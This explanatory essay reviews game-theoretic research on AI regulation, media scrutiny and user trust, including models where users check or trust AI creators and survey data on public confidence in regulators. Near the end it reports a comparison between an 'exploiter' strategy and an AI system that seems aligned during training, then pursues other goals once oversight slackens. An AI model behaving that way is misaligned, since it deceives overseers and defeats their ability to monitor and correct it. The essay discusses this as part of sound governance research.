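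People do seem to connect trust with regulation. In the same survey, those who considered the rules adequate trusted AI much more, with a correlation of 0.67. When the researchers compared predictors of trust, belief in safeguards combined with confidence in the organisations that build and use AI had a weight of 0.62, against 0.11 for knowledge of AI. But 43% considered the rules sufficient while only 17% knew of any, so many people must have approved of rules they had never heard of. Trust may also affect how people view regulation, if those who like AI assume that someone is overseeing it.

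American evidence is even less favourable. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 67% of US adults had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively in February 2026, up from 62% in 2024. Over the same period, the share who used chatbots rose from a third to about half. If most people trusted AI conditionally, falling confidence should have slowed adoption. These users behave more like people who expect some benefit from AI whatever the regulator does.

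Party loyalty seems to matter too. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, low confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Policy changed with the president, so some of this may be a response to what the government did, but both groups were judging the same government. They agree more on whether it has done enough. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, majorities across the political spectrum said it had done too little.

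Alalawi and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and propose ways to help users judge regulators. They want regulators to publish which of their methods for testing models are reliable. Governments would keep a register of models so that users could match each evaluation to the system it covers. Regulators would also announce their tests in advance and later explain any changes, which would make it harder to pass off a cursory check as a thorough one. Academics and journalists would help explain the results to the public.

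They also want governments to build up their own capacity to test AI, as Britain did with its AI Safety Institute, and to subsidise promising evaluators. In the model, such support lowers the cost of enforcement. When that cost is 5, a reduction of just over 1 is enough to make enforcement worthwhile again under conditional trust.

The reply is strongest for large customers. Alalawi and colleagues single out big enterprises that serve many other users. A hospital or a bank can afford staff to read evaluations. If such customers account for more than an eighth of adoption, they could in principle discipline regulators on behalf of everyone else.

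Users have less influence where there is only one regulator. With several auditors, a hospital can reject a system that a lax one approved and buy one that a stricter one has checked, although the model does not include such choices between systems. If the only regulator is lax, the hospital's only alternative is to go without AI. That puts pressure on the regulator only if its budget depends on how many people use AI, so a public authority with a fixed budget would lose no funding.

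## How users find out: media reports and the cost of checking

In the game where conditional trust worked, every user automatically knew whether a regulator did its job. Real users have to learn this from somebody, and finding it out takes time or money. Powers and his co-authors have since built three models that take this into account. Journalists and other commentators supply the information in the first two, and users check for themselves in the third.

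### Reports on creators and reports on regulators

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds the commentariat, taken from the 2023 article's square, as a fourth population alongside users, creators and regulators. The paper appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and online in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* in April 2026.

A commentator in this model either investigates, which costs *c*<sub>I</sub> and always yields the truth, or guesses and is wrong with probability *p*<sub>w</sub>. A correct report earns the commentator a reputational gain of *b*<sub>I</sub>, and a wrong one costs it *c*<sub>w</sub>. Users either follow the reports or never adopt AI. If a share *y* of users follows them, investigating pays when

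*y* *p*<sub>w</sub>(*b*<sub>I</sub> + *c*<sub>w</sub>) > *c*<sub>I</sub>.

Suppose guesses are wrong half the time, the reputational gain and loss are both 1, and every user follows the reports. The left side is then 1, so commentators will investigate if it costs 0.5 but not if it costs 5. If fewer than half of users follow the reports, commentators won't investigate even at 0.5. When commentators only guess, creators do better by building unsafe systems. Users may still follow the guesses, as long as an unsafe system leaves them slightly better off than no system.

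What commentators investigate matters a great deal. If they report on creators, a creator that turns unsafe loses all its customers, which costs it 4 and saves it 0.5. Regulators gain nothing by enforcing, so they stop, and AI stays safe without them. Balabanova and colleagues call this "soft" regulation. (Their list of stable outcomes omits this one, though their own table of eigenvalues shows that it is stable.)

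If commentators report on regulators, users adopt AI only where the regulator enforces the rules. This is conditional trust again, now based on media reports, and as before it works if enforcement is not too expensive.

On these numbers, reports on creators deter defection better. They leave a creator that defects 3.5 worse off, regardless of the cost of enforcement. When the reports are about regulators, the creator faces only the fine and ends up 1 worse off. But the model assumes that both kinds of investigation cost commentators the same. Finding out whether an AI system is safe can take specialists and a lot of computing power, whereas a reporter might learn from public records whether a regulator has ever fined anyone. A newspaper with a small budget could sensibly choose to investigate the regulator.

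A more serious weakness is that the model holds *p*<sub>w</sub> fixed, so guesses stay wrong half the time whatever creators do. Once every creator builds safely, a commentator who praised every system would always be right without investigating. Investigating would stop being worthwhile, and creators could then defect unnoticed. The model rules this out, so the lasting combination of good journalism and safe AI may depend heavily on that assumption.

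Balabanova and colleagues also ran simulations that set the cost of investigating at 5 and varied the reputational stakes. When the stakes were low, accurate reporting collapsed and unsafe AI spread. Higher stakes brought accurate reporting back. By the formula above, the reputational gain and loss must add up to more than 10 for that to happen, even if every user follows the reports.

GPT-4o and Mistral Large then played the four roles in one-shot games run with the FAIRGAME software. Commentators investigated when the reputational gain was high enough, and users nearly always adopted AI. Creators were highly cooperative when commentators investigated them, and less so when commentators investigated regulators. Regulators mostly failed to enforce in both versions, although the theory predicts this only when commentators report on creators.

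### Media without a regulator

Journalists have sometimes changed companies' behaviour without a regulator's help. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) recall that a Google search feature suggested putting glue on pizza, and that Google improved it after ridicule spread from social media to the press. OpenAI dropped contract clauses that stopped departing employees from criticising it after Vox reported on them. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues left regulators out of their model to see how far such pressure could go by itself.

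Users have four options. They can always adopt AI, never adopt it, follow good media or follow bad media. Good media judge a creator correctly with probability *q* and charge the user a fee. Bad media are free and no better than a coin toss. If all users follow good media, a safe creator makes a share *q* of its possible sales and an unsafe one makes 1 − *q*. Safe development therefore pays when

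(2*q* − 1)*b*<sub>P</sub> > *c*<sub>P</sub>.

In one example, the sales benefit *b*<sub>P</sub> is 0.4 and the safety cost *c*<sub>P</sub> is 0.2, so good media have to be right more than 75% of the time. They are right 90% of the time and charge 0.05. A user gains 0.4 from a safe system and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one.

In this model, when good media succeed in getting creators to build safely, users have less reason to follow them. If every creator builds safely, a user who follows good media earns 0.31, because the media wrongly warn against a tenth of safe systems and the fee takes another 0.05. A user who adopts blindly earns 0.40, so other users copy the blind adopter. Once the share who follow good media drops below 62.5%, with everyone else adopting blindly, creators earn more by building unsafe systems. When more than about 12% of creators are unsafe, following good media is worth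 the fee again, and the cycle repeats.

Sometimes the cycle never starts. If more than about 70% of creators are unsafe, people who follow good media do worse than people who avoid AI, so nobody is left to reward a safe creator. When user strategies were equally common at the start, the example cycled if half the creators began as safe, but collapsed if only 45% did. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points with the safety cost and the media fee both at 0.1, and 38.6% of them ended with only unsafe AI that nobody used. Populations of limited size did better, because people who switched strategy at random could restart cooperation even after a complete collapse.

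With the other values held fixed, cooperation broke down when the media fee passed about 0.35 or the safety cost passed about 0.25. The fee has a limit because, at 90% accuracy, a user can expect at most 0.36 from safe AI, so a report that costs more is not worth buying.

The average cooperation rate over all starting points was 0.54. This rate is the average of the share of creators who build safely and the share of users who adopt. It therefore counts a user who adopts an unsafe system as a success, which makes the media look somewhat more effective than they are.

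### Trust as checking less often

Even users willing to pay for good reports have to know which reports are good. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) point out that information about reputations also needs checking, since reviews can be fake and language models make plausible fakes easy to produce. Their paper, with Powers as corresponding author, belongs to a line of research that tries to explain checking.

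This line of research begins with *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020; published in a journal in 2021), which defined trust by what people do. For example, a customer trusts a shopkeeper if they stop counting their change after a few honest visits. Trusting saves the customer effort, but they may not notice if the shopkeeper cheats them later.

They tested whether such trust could survive in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any single round by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The trusting player checks its partner every round until the partner has cooperated three more times than it has cheated. After that, the trusting player cooperates and checks only one round in four. If it catches the partner cheating, it goes back to checking every round. One rival, an exploiter, cooperates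 until the other player trusts it and then cheats.

Trust was the most common strategy when each check reduced a player's payoff by up to about 0.3, compared with the 1 gained from a round of mutual cooperation. Players lost out to exploiters if they checked too rarely and wasted effort if they checked too often. Exploiters also won when relationships were short and the stakes very high, because a single betrayal then gained them more than continued cooperation would have. Han and colleagues expected people to rely on trust more with AI than with each other, since AI systems are harder to check and their designers may hide relevant information.

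Perret and colleagues extended the result to other games and to players who make mistakes. Someone who checks every round retaliates after a single mistake, while someone who checks occasionally may never notice it, so the relationship survives. They also cite modest support for the theory from an experiment in which human participants played an investment game for several rounds. When information about the partner cost money, people bought less of it, and they bought less in later rounds.

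### Five kinds of user

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, applied this idea to users and creators who deal with each other for ten rounds. Each creator builds either safe or unsafe AI throughout. The table gives a user's average payoff per round when a safe system is worth 4, an unsafe one does 0.8 of harm, and each check has a monitoring cost *m* of 0.5.

| User's strategy | What the user does | Safe creator | Unsafe creator |
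|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | Adopts every round and never checks | 4 | −0.8 |
| Never adopt | Stays away | 0 | 0 |
| Always check | Adopts at first, checks every round, and adopts again only if the last round was safe | 3.5 | −0.58 |
| Trusting | Checks every round until three in a row are safe, then keeps adopting and checks a quarter of the time | 3.76 | −0.58 |
| Distrusting | Checks every round until three in a row are unsafe, then stays away and checks a quarter of the time | 3.5 | −0.32 |

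A few users who check can make safety more profitable for creators, which protects the other users too. Suppose a creator gains 4 from each round of adoption, safety costs 0.5 and the fine for being unsafe is only 0.1. A safe creator then earns 3.5 per round. An unsafe one earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, but averages only 0.39 from one who does, because that user leaves after the first of the ten rounds. If all users adopt at first, being unsafe is more profitable only when more than about 89% of them never check.

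The 11% or so of users who check get nothing extra for deterring unsafe creators. While creators are safe, a trusting user earns 0.24 less than one who adopts blindly, so people switch to blind adoption until too few checkers remain to deter creators from being unsafe. Good media failed because of the same free-rider problem.

Outcomes get worse as the cost of checking rises. Leaving an unsafe creator after one round saves a user 0.72 per round on average. If a check costs more than that, users who check every round do worse than blind adopters, even when every creator is unsafe. In simulations with a low monitoring cost, distrusting users spread and creators became safe. At a cost of 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, users adopted AI blindly, then gave up on it after creators defected.

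Bashir and colleagues repeated the exercise with Q-learning, a method in which each simulated agent learns from its own past payoffs instead of copying others. The simulation had 100 users and 100 creators, each trying a random action 1% of the time. Safe AI now persisted at higher monitoring costs. At a cost of 1, enough trusting users remained to keep most creators building safe AI, and the system collapsed into unsafe AI and no adoption only at a cost of 2.

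When the agents tried random actions 10% of the time, 56% of creators were still safe at a monitoring cost of 2. This is probably partly because three of the five user strategies involve checking, so random choices alone keep about 6% of users checking, more than half of the 11% needed in the example above. When agents learned faster and experimented less, safe creators had disappeared by the time the monitoring cost reached 1. Real users who never experiment would presumably be just as easy to exploit.

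### Whether a fine could do the job alone

Bashir and colleagues conclude that neither regulation alone nor blind trust is enough to prevent bad outcomes. Their own equations do not bear this out for regulation. For very large populations, they find three simple outcomes that can last:

- Nobody adopts AI and creators build it unsafely. This can last if unsafe AI does users net harm.
- Everybody adopts unsafe AI. This can last if unsafe AI still benefits users a little and the fine is below the safety cost.
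- Everybody adopts safe AI. This can last if the fine exceeds the safety cost.

In the third outcome, no user checks anything. A large enough fine keeps creators developing AI safely while everyone trusts them blindly, and Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that strong punishment can produce blind adoption without help from the trusting strategies. The runs in which the monitoring cost determined the outcome, including the Q-learning ones, used a fine of 0.1, a fifth of the safety cost, so they show what checking can do where regulation is weak.

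If unsafe AI does net harm, no fine, however large, rules out the outcome in which nobody adopts AI, because creators in this model pay the fine only when someone uses their system. A creator without users saves 0.5 by staying unsafe and risks no fine. Regulation can therefore preserve safe AI but may fail to bring it about. Users who are willing to try a system and check it make the better outcome easier to reach. A regulator could also prevent the outcome without adoption by fining creators for releasing an unsafe system, whether or not anyone adopts it.

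*Trust or Check?* makes a bigger assumption, that every unsafe creator with customers pays the fine. The earlier game included regulators and showed why they might not bother to impose it. So the case against relying on regulation alone rests on regulators' motives, which *Trust or Check?* leaves out.

The model also leaves out the exploiter from the 2020 model, who behaves well until trusted. Because creators here never change, a user who checks once in the first round learns how that creator will always behave, and the trusting user's later checks never catch anyone. The advice that users should stay at least partly vigilant is sensible, but the support for it comes from the 2020 model. Perret and colleagues treat the exploiter as a plausible description of AI itself, comparing it to a system that appears aligned with human goals during training and pursues other goals once people stop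 watching closely.

### Biased media and systems nobody can inspect

Media reports may be biased, or AI companies may influence them. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* lists the ways large AI companies control the public narrative and influence regulation. Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI’s control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat*, an account of the same research, includes independent investigative journalism and independent audits among the remedies. Both need funding, but the Forum on Information and Democracy (2026) warns that generative AI is adding to the economic pressure on independent media.

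Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes unbiased media and users who each follow only one source. They propose another model in which an outlet starts out trusting or distrusting every creator and changes its mind only if its investigation uncovers the truth. They note that such an outlet could be biased and still useful. Their existing equations suggest the same, because the deterrent for creators is the gap between how often media recommend safe systems and how often they recommend unsafe ones. In the example with a safety cost of 0.2, a hostile outlet that recommended 60% of safe systems and no unsafe ones would still make safety worthwhile for creators. An outlet that recommended every system would have no effect, however many people followed it. They still write that government enforcement is needed to ensure safety in all circumstances.

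The other objection is that ordinary users cannot practically inspect a complex AI system, as Knowles and Richards had argued about the public. Han and colleagues had already answered that expert auditors with professional codes of ethics could inspect it for them. Bashir and colleagues add standardised documentation, independent evaluations and published reports by "red teams", testers who try to make a system misbehave. Users would then only have to read the results.

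This lowers the user's cost a great deal, but auditors must also be paid, and they can cut corners just as regulators can. Powers's 2018 solution for commons was to pay monitors from the common pool, but users in these two models still decide individually whether to pay for good media or for a check. Neither model includes the obvious counterpart to that pool, a levy on AI sales to fund investigators and auditors.
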